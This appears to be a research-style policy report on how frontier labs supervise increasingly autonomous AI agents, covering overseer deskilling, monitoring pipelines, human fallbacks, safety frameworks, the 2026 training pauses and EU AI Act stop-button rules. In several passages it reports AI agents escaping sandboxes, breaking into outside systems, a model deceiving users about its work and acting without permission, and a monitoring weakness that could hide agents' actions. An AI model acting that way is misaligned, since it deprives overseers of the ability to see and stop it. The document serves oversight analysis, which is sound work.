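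Claude's share of the code is not enough to tell how much practice engineers have lost, because total output has also grown. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80 per cent of it, the remaining 20 per cent would still be 1.6 times the engineer's entire daily output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90 per cent, the remainder would be 0.8 times that output. The amount engineers actually wrote is lower, since people did not write all of the remainder, and it varies between employees. One had written no code for about five months. It is more certain that each engineer is now responsible for far more code that she did not write.

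The second figure uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels, which run from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached AL4 in 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, solve it, test the solution and put it into use by itself.

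Anthropic made these measurements itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the company's own models did the rating. An engineer who steers Claude for an hour and then writes "Claude fixed it" might push the rating up. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company concedes that the field has no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries a risk.

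METR, the non-profit that studied OpenAI's agents, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found human researchers remained in control and used AI largely as a research assistant. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. These findings broadly support Anthropic's description, but outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

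### The supervision that remains

In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. A monitoring program checks every action before the agent carries it out. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 21,000, or roughly one in 47,000. A second program scans the agents' transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human reviewer.

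Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged. If that rate and Mint's weekly total describe the same transcripts, the agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and the reviewers see at most about one in a million. Engineers also see the results of the tasks they assign, so people look at much more of the agents' work than these 50 cases. But an engineer who checks whether her own task succeeded may not notice a pattern across thousands of other tasks, such as the message board that OpenAI's agents built.

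Claude also automatically reviews each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it can be merged. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures. The reviewer adds a useful check because engineers had missed those bugs, but it would have missed the other two thirds. Human review has become a bottleneck because people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it.

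The models also change quickly. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. A supervisor who has just learned one model's typical mistakes may therefore have to start again with its successor a month or two later.

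### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, why supervising a machine is poor preparation for taking over from it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who also has to watch the machine and step in when it fails. Since it tends to fail when something unusual has happened, stepping in takes more skill than the routine work did. But the routine work kept the operator in practice. Manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom apply.

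An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant has been doing, and someone who has only been watching needs time to work that out. Bainbridge cites research showing that people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If the operator cannot follow how the computer makes decisions, he can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

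The loss of hands-on experience can take years to show. Bainbridge observed that the first supervisors of automated plants drew on their experience of running them by hand, which later generations would lack. Anthropic's senior engineers likewise learned their trade before Claude Code existed. The company says new employees used to start with small, well-defined repairs, then chose their own methods for reaching a set goal, and finally decided which problems deserved attention. Claude can now do most of the work in the first two stages. The company still needs people to judge which problems deserve attention, but it has not shown how newcomers will learn to do this without the earlier stages.

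In an incident that Anthropic presents as a success, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and a little text about the incident, and in about two hours it found the obscure debugging flag responsible and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that this would normally have taken two to three days. Such help would have been useful to Knight Capital's staff, who could not trace their own misunderstood flag in time. But an engineer who spent those two or three days on the problem would also have learned how the training system fits together. Another employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

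Colleagues also learn from one another when they ask for help. An Anthropic employee recalls that small favours, such as getting a script to run, used to make people aware of each other's work. Claude is faster and creates no obligation to return the favour, so staff ask each other for help less often. As a result, they may be slower to find out who understands a failing component, or may not notice that only one person does.

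Bainbridge's operators often had only minutes to regain control of a process that was still running, so her argument is weaker where a developer can take a faulty model offline before correcting it. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in operator training, but she did not argue against automation.

### What people lose when AI helps

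A randomised experiment at Anthropic tested whether people learn less when AI helps them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew the Python language but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. All completed short exercises with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation and was largest on questions about finding errors. The assisted group finished the exercises about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance.

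Participants who had the assistant write the code or fix their errors scored below 40 per cent on average, while those who asked it to explain ideas or questioned it about code it had written averaged 65 per cent or more. The participants chose these approaches themselves, so the better learners may simply have been more curious.

The experiment is good evidence about a beginner's first hour with unfamiliar software. It did not measure how much people remembered months later or whether experts forget what they already know. The assistant in the experiment worked through a chat window, while Claude Code can do the whole task, which probably leaves the user with even less practice. For overseers, the weakness in finding errors matters most, because they need that skill to review code that an agent has written.

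A study of bowel examinations in Poland suggests that experts can lose skill as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that introduced AI to point out suspicious growths during the examination. It compares 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

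The 19 doctors were experienced, and the study measured how they worked without the AI, as they would have to in a fallback. But the study did not assign the two periods at random, so differences between the patients, a heavier workload or another change at the centres could explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a moving image is also a quick visual task, whereas an engineer reviewing a change to a training program can take an afternoon, look things up and run a test.

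Both studies give reason to doubt that supervisors keep their skills just by keeping their jobs, though neither tested whether people overlook dangerous behaviour by a frontier model. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so the exposure is considerable.

Asking staff whether they still feel competent would not settle whether they are. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that Claude had raised their output about fourfold, but Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the company's use of a staff survey in a risk report. It criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. People who misjudge how much AI helps them may also misjudge how well they would manage without it.

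### AI as teacher, reviewer and safety researcher

AI could also make oversight easier to sustain. It can explain an old program to a new employee at any hour, without her worrying about wasting a colleague's time. An agent can log every command it tried, including the failures that engineers rarely write down. Fogbank's makers left few such records. These logs would not capture everything that people know but can't explain, but they could make an engineer's departure less damaging. The better learners in Shen and Tamkin's experiment show that AI can teach if the user wants to understand the answer.

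AI also does maintenance that people keep putting off. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 repairs that cut one type of error in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Forgotten code like Knight's Power Peg can survive for years because removing it is tedious and seems to bring no benefit. If agents remove such code, overseers will face fewer surprises.

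The more ambitious hope is that AI can replace scarce safety researchers. Also in April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which agents based on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The weaker model is in a similar position to people who supervise systems more capable than themselves. The floor was the weak model's performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Researchers try to train the strong model with only the weak one's guidance and measure how much of the gap they close. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a score of 70 would close half the gap.

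Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The result did not carry over cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

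The agents succeeded largely because that score let them try many ideas and keep the ones that worked. It also made their work relatively easy to check, since people could rerun the final method and measure the gap themselves. Many safety questions have no such score. If an agent reports that a model has no hidden goals, a reviewer has to judge whether the agent's tests could have revealed one. To do that, the reviewer needs to know how models are trained and how they can deceive a test, and researchers learn much of this by doing such studies themselves.

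Some evidence suggests that human judgement still adds a good deal. Anthropic took 129 moments when an employee had gone off course in a real research session, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, did better than the person in 64 per cent of cases. In 127 other moments, where the person had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. A Claude model judged both tests, so the exact percentages warrant some caution.

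Claude writes most of the code, reviews changes, judges whether coding sessions succeeded and rates how much of the research it leads, so one blind spot could cause failures in several of these roles. For example, Claude could miss the same fault when writing code and when reviewing it. A model from another developer might have different blind spots, though it may have learned from much of the same public text. People can help most by choosing some of the tests themselves and occasionally redoing a piece of work from scratch, which would also keep them in practice.

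Outside evaluators provide another check, and METR reached a less reassuring conclusion about Anthropic than the company did itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's staff disagreed among themselves on some points. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that METR takes no payment for such work, although developers give it access to their models. Such evaluators are scarce, and they can examine only what the company allows.

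### Working without AI

Halting a model also takes it away from the people investigating it. If Anthropic suspected a serious fault in Claude, it might have to stop using Claude to write repairs and review code. The export order of June 2026 had some of this effect when it barred foreign staff from the two newest models, which they used in their own work. A human fallback is the ability to keep essential work going without the model. It needs triggers, named people, a practised procedure and a minimum level of service that staff have shown they can provide.

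The triggers are the conditions under which staff stop relying on the AI. They might include an agent tampering with its logs or a monitor that stops reporting. Staff must be able to recognise these conditions without asking the suspect model. A person's well-founded distrust should also count as a trigger, since a capable system may produce no clear alarm.

The named people each need a deputy, the right to declare an AI emergency, and passwords that work without an agent's help. Someone has to decide how long the AI stays off and who may bring it back. It is safest to bring the AI back gradually, at first letting it only make suggestions that people compare with their own decisions.

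Practice can show whether the procedure works. Suppose a developer switches off its coding agents one morning and asks the staff on call to restore last month's version of a model. They find the instructions, but these rely on an agent to run a script. The engineer who wrote the script has left, and nobody else has read it. The staff work out what it does by the afternoon, but they would have less time in a real emergency. The developer can then rewrite the instructions and repeat the exercise with different people.

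The minimum service has to be modest. A company that switches off its AI cannot go back to working as it did in 2024, because it still uses the code that AI has written since then. People also could not take over all the monitoring. At five minutes each, reading Anthropic's 100,000 flagged transcripts a week would occupy more than 200 full-time employees, who would first need software to find those transcripts. It would be sensible to shut down most of the 30,000 agents so that people can monitor the work that remains. A developer might then promise that for three days its staff can halt any model, withdraw any agent's permissions, restore an earlier version and handle the most urgent security alerts.

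Many chemical plants have separate safety systems that shut down a unit when its pressure or temperature passes a limit, whatever the production-optimising software is doing. Operators who have forgotten how to run the unit by hand can still count on it to reach a safe state, but they may be unable to keep it producing. A hospital or water company that depends on AI may not be able to close for three days.

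A less disruptive fallback is to switch to an older model that staff trust. This preserves much of the company's working speed and may be enough if the fault is new to the latest model. It fails if the older model has the same fault, or if a court or regulator has ordered both offline. An organisation could reasonably rely on an older model for ordinary work and keep a way to stop systems and withdraw access without any AI.

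A company that has never tried to do its essential tasks without AI has no sound basis for claiming that it could. Critics can fairly object that drills take skilled people away from other safety work, and that practising a task AI does better may seem pointless. The loss of staff time is a good reason to limit drills to a few essential tasks. Perez, who wants the law to provide for failed attempts to stop an AI system, includes fallbacks that do not depend on AI among his safeguards. He finds that the continuity rules he examined do not require organisations to maintain such fallbacks, so an organisation can comply even if none of its staff could still do the work by hand.

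## Company safety frameworks: who inside a laboratory can stop a model

Frontier developers can usually halt their own models faster than any regulator could, and their safety frameworks set out who decides. In 2026 OpenAI paused training in August and again in September, then cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also suspended some of its tests and training. Both companies have shown that they can stop, but they have said much less about which person gives the order. The plans to let outside evaluators work inside the companies do not give those evaluators the power to stop anything.

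At least 12 companies have published a safety framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Nine of the frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stricter safeguards.

### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm before release, while one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown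 flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

When a test suggests that an unreleased model can do this, the staff who ran the test compare the model's score with a level they fixed beforehand. They also consider other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and tests by outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, calls the result "a holistic judgment". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from several parts of the company, then reviews the case. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group's advice can range from approving a release to asking for more tests or stronger protections.

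OpenAI's advisory group only makes recommendations. The company's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone he designates, can approve or reject them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. If the group recommends a halt and the chief executive disagrees, only the board can order the halt, and only if it learns of the dispute in time.

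The chief executive's right to designate someone is the closest thing to a deputy in this chain. It works better for a planned absence than a sudden one, because the chief executive has to designate the person beforehand. The people who prepare the evidence can also be missing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was looking for a head of preparedness to lead the framework's technical strategy and execution. The rules stayed in force during the search, but a newcomer to that post would have had to learn them before the next difficult case.

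For a model at the Critical level, the framework explicitly requires OpenAI to stop further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it also controls when the halt ends.

The rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model did meet the threshold. Pausing only part of the work may have been a sensible reading of the rule, since some of the work was on safety, but nobody outside the company had a say in which parts continued.

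### From an alarm to a halt

Emergencies take a shorter route that bypasses the advisory group and the chief executive. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Because three teams receive the alert, one unavailable engineer does not block the response, but the teams still need to know which of them acts if they disagree.

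According to Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, OpenAI told 31 members of Congress on 2 September that it was working towards fully autonomous shutdowns for severe cases. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

1. A researcher who starts a job gets an identification number for it from Control Room. Any job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, a reasoned argument that the work is safe enough.
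2. Each time the job asks a model for output, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
3. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitoring program sends Control Room its number.
4. Control Room refuses all further requests from that job. The model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds, a delay caused by the temporary storage of earlier permissions.

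If OpenAI meets all these targets, it can halt a job a little over an hour after monitoring detects a problem. In July, its staff took more than five and a half hours after the decisive alert to begin stopping the runs. The new design also deals with the stale permissions that the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warned about, although OpenAI has yet to remove the last 35 seconds.

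Control Room cuts off the job's access to the model but does not end the job. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that the underlying research process may keep running. A script that an agent has already launched could presumably finish, so someone on staff still needs to be able to find it and shut it down.

If Control Room fails, the system refuses all requests, so losing the stop button also stops the agents. This is a good failsafe for research, but not for a system that has to keep working. OpenAI uses other tools to take down the models that serve its customers.

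### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the European code

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer for decisions about whether a model can proceed. Under the May 2025 version, staff sent their report on a model's abilities to this officer and the chief executive, who decided together whether the model had reached a threshold. If they wanted to go ahead, they first had to share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic also promised to practise its response to emergencies, including pausing training. Such an exercise could show whether a halt still worked with one of the two decision-makers away.

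Google DeepMind relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reached an alert threshold needed a response plan, which went to bodies such as the AGI Safety Council for approval. Losing one member usually disrupts a committee less than losing the only officer in charge would disrupt a company. But a committee has to meet before it can act, and members who each have one vote may find it easy to leave it to the others to vote for an unpopular halt.

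The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks its signatories to divide responsibility more systematically. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most capable models, they must assign four tasks: overseeing the company's handling of severe risks, managing those risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is adequate. They must assign responsibility at levels from the board and executives down to the working teams, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to maintain a culture in which employees can raise concerns without retaliation.

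The code does not set a minimum number of qualified people or require a named deputy for each task. A company could give one expert everything she needs and still lose the ability to judge a model if she resigns.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its public summary under the code. It requires OpenAI, before accepting a risk, to record why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Someone who joins a year later can then see when to reopen the decision. A similar record could have helped the programmers at Knight Capital before they switched on an old flag. OpenAI's controls on access to unreleased weights also include approval by several people, which could delay an engineer who needs the weights for an urgent repair.

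### The stops of 2026

| Stop | Who announced it | What it covered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The company, on 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training resumed; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic's summer pause | The company, on 31 August | Cyber tests with outside partners and riskier training environments | The training environments were on hold for several weeks |
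| OpenAI's September pause | The company, in September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Both resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, in an interview in late September | The planned public release | OpenAI cancelled the release but kept the underlying model for further training |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. The model often has access to tools during this stage, so it can do damage before any customer has used it.

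OpenAI's first measure after the Hugging Face incident was broader than the later two-week pause. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped its most capable models from working on research computers in any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff soon restored a limited, safer way to run code, then decided job by job what could resume. Safety research was among the first work to move to the new environments. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued while the largest remained on hold.

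Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed until their work met the new requirements, for "as long as it takes to get there" (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI estimates that monitoring now uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also reports that the new security was very costly and greatly delayed its research. OpenAI's acceptance of this expense and delay makes the August pause fairly good evidence that it can restrain itself, though the pause came after a public embarrassment and after the company had found its own defences inadequate.

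In September, an agent in training exploited a faulty DNS setting and got online. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In the spring, security staff did not start investigating until a month after agents were first seen online.

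OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it, and announced the restart on 23 October. Unlike in early July, OpenAI tested its repairs before it resumed, by having teams of AI agents attack them. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the internet, according to the company statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI then repaired the weaknesses they had found.

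One weakness was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Its developers had fixed the fault in their source code in February, without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. OpenAI could hardly have found this weakness by checking its own rules. The attack exercise gave staff information they lacked, and 11 days was enough time to act on it.

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Such a model would be harder to oversee, because people partly rely on an agent's own account of its work. OpenAI said the September training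 pause did not cover the model.

Sam Altman described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since users would not have liked the model. If so, OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety reason. The company also had GPT-6 Astra, less than a month old, to sell in the meantime. The cancellation shows that bad test results reach people who can stop a release, but it provides little evidence of what OpenAI would do if its safety staff distrusted a model that customers loved.

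### Four things an answer must contain

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose asking every laboratory who inside it can say no, and they set four conditions for an acceptable answer. It must name a decision owner, meaning a person with defined authority and not just a committee or a job title. It must give the date when the arrangement came into force and a number that someone else can measure. It must also describe a stop that staff have used or tested under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened. They would prefer the answer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process.

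OpenAI is a good company to try this on, because it has stopped several things and published details.

**Decision owner.** OpenAI does not meet this condition. The announcement of the August pause is credited only to "OpenAI". Glaese and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke to the press about the pause, and Jain explained the cancelled release, but this does not show that any of them made the decisions. The framework gives the final say to the chief executive or his designate, which narrows the possibilities but does not establish who ordered each pause or whether anyone had argued against it.

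OpenAI does better on dates. The duty to monitor all of Astra's tool use began on 7 August, and training resumed on 1 October. The August announcement describes a two-week pause but doesn't give its start or end date, so outsiders cannot check it against other events.

The available figures, including 35 seconds for Control Room and 30 minutes for checking an alert, measure how fast OpenAI can stop a job once someone has decided to. Rosenbacke and colleagues are more interested in how many decisions changed after someone challenged them, because a high count of stops can mean either vigilant staff or poor work earlier on. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended a job or how many false alarms have led to a stop.

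OpenAI has clearly used its stops, but the evidence from independent observers is weaker. CIOL found no independent test results for Control Room, and OpenAI organised the September attack exercise itself.

A reply that lacks any of the four elements does not count as an answer under the test's rule. That is harsh on a company that did halt expensive work, but it accurately describes what outsiders can verify. OpenAI could easily improve its result by naming the person who makes the final decision and inviting METR to watch a Control Room drill.

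Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that naming decision-makers has drawbacks. Someone with too much personally at stake may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. The researchers would therefore judge whether the decision-maker considered the evidence and answered warnings in writing, not whether the decision turned out well. A published list of decision-makers also shows outsiders whom to pressure. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such records.

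The test also leaves a gap in continuity because it does not require a deputy. A laboratory could name its decision owner, give a date and a number, and demonstrate that it can halt the model. If the decision owner then fell ill and nobody else could give the order, the laboratory would be unable to stop the model despite having passed the test. A fifth requirement, that someone else has also carried out the stop while the decision owner was unavailable, would close this gap.

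### Rules that a company can rewrite

Companies have good reasons to want room for judgement. When OpenAI wrote the April 2025 framework, it could not have foreseen hundreds of agents attacking another company during a test. Until the summer of 2026, it mainly monitored the work it considered riskiest and missed other tests and training runs that used tools. OpenAI could extend the monitoring within weeks, while a legislature might have needed a year. Jain's stated reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra also had little to do with the framework's three dangerous abilities, so a company that followed only its published thresholds might have released the model.

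The same freedom lets a company loosen its rules when they become inconvenient. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a new version. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

A serious argument for this change, as Rosenbacke and colleagues concede, is that a careful company that stops while its rivals continue may lose years of work without making the world any safer. But the new condition makes a pause least likely when competition is closest, which is also when a company is under the greatest pressure to cut corners. Under such a rule, an engineer who wants to halt a model must show both that it is dangerous and that the company is far enough ahead. The second is a commercial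 judgement, and her managers will usually claim to know more about it than she does.

Anthropic still suspended some tests and training that summer, so the change did not end its willingness to stop. The suspension was narrower than a pause in development, and it followed the discovery that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The evidence suggests that voluntary restraint works reasonably well after an embarrassing incident and for part of a company's work. It has not yet lasted long when a competitor did not stop.

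Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began revising its framework as its models approached or reached the critical levels the framework describes. OpenAI says the new safeguards are not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, and the changes announced so far are stricter. Outsiders can judge the revision partly by whether it keeps the Critical halt rule and whether it requires someone other than OpenAI to agree that the safeguards are sufficient.

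Laboratories face pressure to continue from several sides. Investors have committed enormous sums, and Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic's computing agreements over 11 months were worth up to $517 billion. The American government does not want a general slowdown either. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, because China would not. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports this alongside Pachocki's view that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki is a scientist at a company that began selling its most powerful model yet around the time he wrote this.

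Critics doubt that the companies want anyone else to restrain them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments had not yet required, such as a policy for reporting serious incidents publicly. Both claims can be true, because a company may sincerely want to be careful and still prefer to decide for itself what that involves.

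Agreements between companies could reduce their fear of falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a contract that, like many treaties, takes effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a joint body for safety standards by early 2027. The body would help most if its members could not leave or rewrite the standards during a dispute over a particular model.

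### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators can see a model before its release and question the people who trained it. They may also remember what the company said six months ago, which is useful when safety teams keep changing.

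METR and Redwood Research published the findings of a pilot review at OpenAI on 22 October. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards in actual use. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two organisations had not verified the repairs, and OpenAI had restarted its most advanced training three weeks before they published. They could warn the company and the public, but OpenAI did not need their consent to restart.

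Amodei compared his plan to bank supervision. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out three things that make bank supervisors effective. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes. The supervisor has a known series of steps, from a question to a warning to an order. She can also act at the end of that series, for example by freezing a product. METR comes close to meeting the first condition because it works unpaid, but it still depends on the company for access.

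Their alternative is an independent team inside each laboratory, paid from a common fund, with the right to stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of ability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. The team would first raise a concern with a named executive, then with the board, then with an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. The companies could set this up by contract before any law required it. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house inspected its members and could suspend or expel them.

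Even real powers may go unused. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but never used its strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. A contract also binds only the companies that sign it, and a laboratory facing an expensive halt could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. The evaluators would need the laboratory's help to understand what they see, and many would have worked for a laboratory before or hope to later. If they set their threshold for a halt too low, they would disrupt safe research, including research on making models safer.

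An outside evaluator with the power to stop a model may also be unavailable. The export order of June 2026 would have barred a British evaluator from Anthropic's newest models. An evaluator could also fall ill, or the laboratory could withdraw her pass during a quarrel, as OpenAI did with its own contact for METR. The contract would therefore need to specify what happens when nobody on the evaluators' side can be reached. Allowing the laboratory to go ahead would let it benefit from every absence, whereas making the training run or release wait for a deputy would give both sides a reason to ensure that one is available.

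## Stop-button laws and what they can halt

A company can rewrite its safety framework or withdraw from a contract with outside evaluators, but it cannot exempt itself from a law. Legislators in Europe and the United States have therefore tried to require stop buttons by law. The European Union has adopted this requirement for high-risk AI systems, but it will not apply until December 2027. In the United States, members of Congress have introduced several "kill switch" bills since July 2026, and California's governor has ordered a study of the idea.

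Perez examined 40 laws, international agreements and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements for stopping a system. None of the 40 fully settled how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve or when the system may resume. South Korea's "emergency shutdown" for intelligent information services, for example, operates only when a government agency requests it.

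### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which supplies a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reprints the text, which requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, guard against trusting its output automatically, and override it. They must also be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. For the hospital, a safe state might be a plain list of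 waiting patients that a nurse then sorts by hand.

Under Article 26, the hospital, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to consider that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Perez criticises the Act for leaving open who may order a suspension, what evidence it should rest on and when operation may resume. A doctor who distrusts the system's ranking may therefore have access to the stop button without knowing whether she is authorised to use it.

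The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a wanted person's face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have each confirmed it. They may work for different organisations, and one of them may be the person operating the system. European or national law can waive the rule for police, border control, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate. These authorities are among the most likely users of such software, so the exception could cover much of its use.

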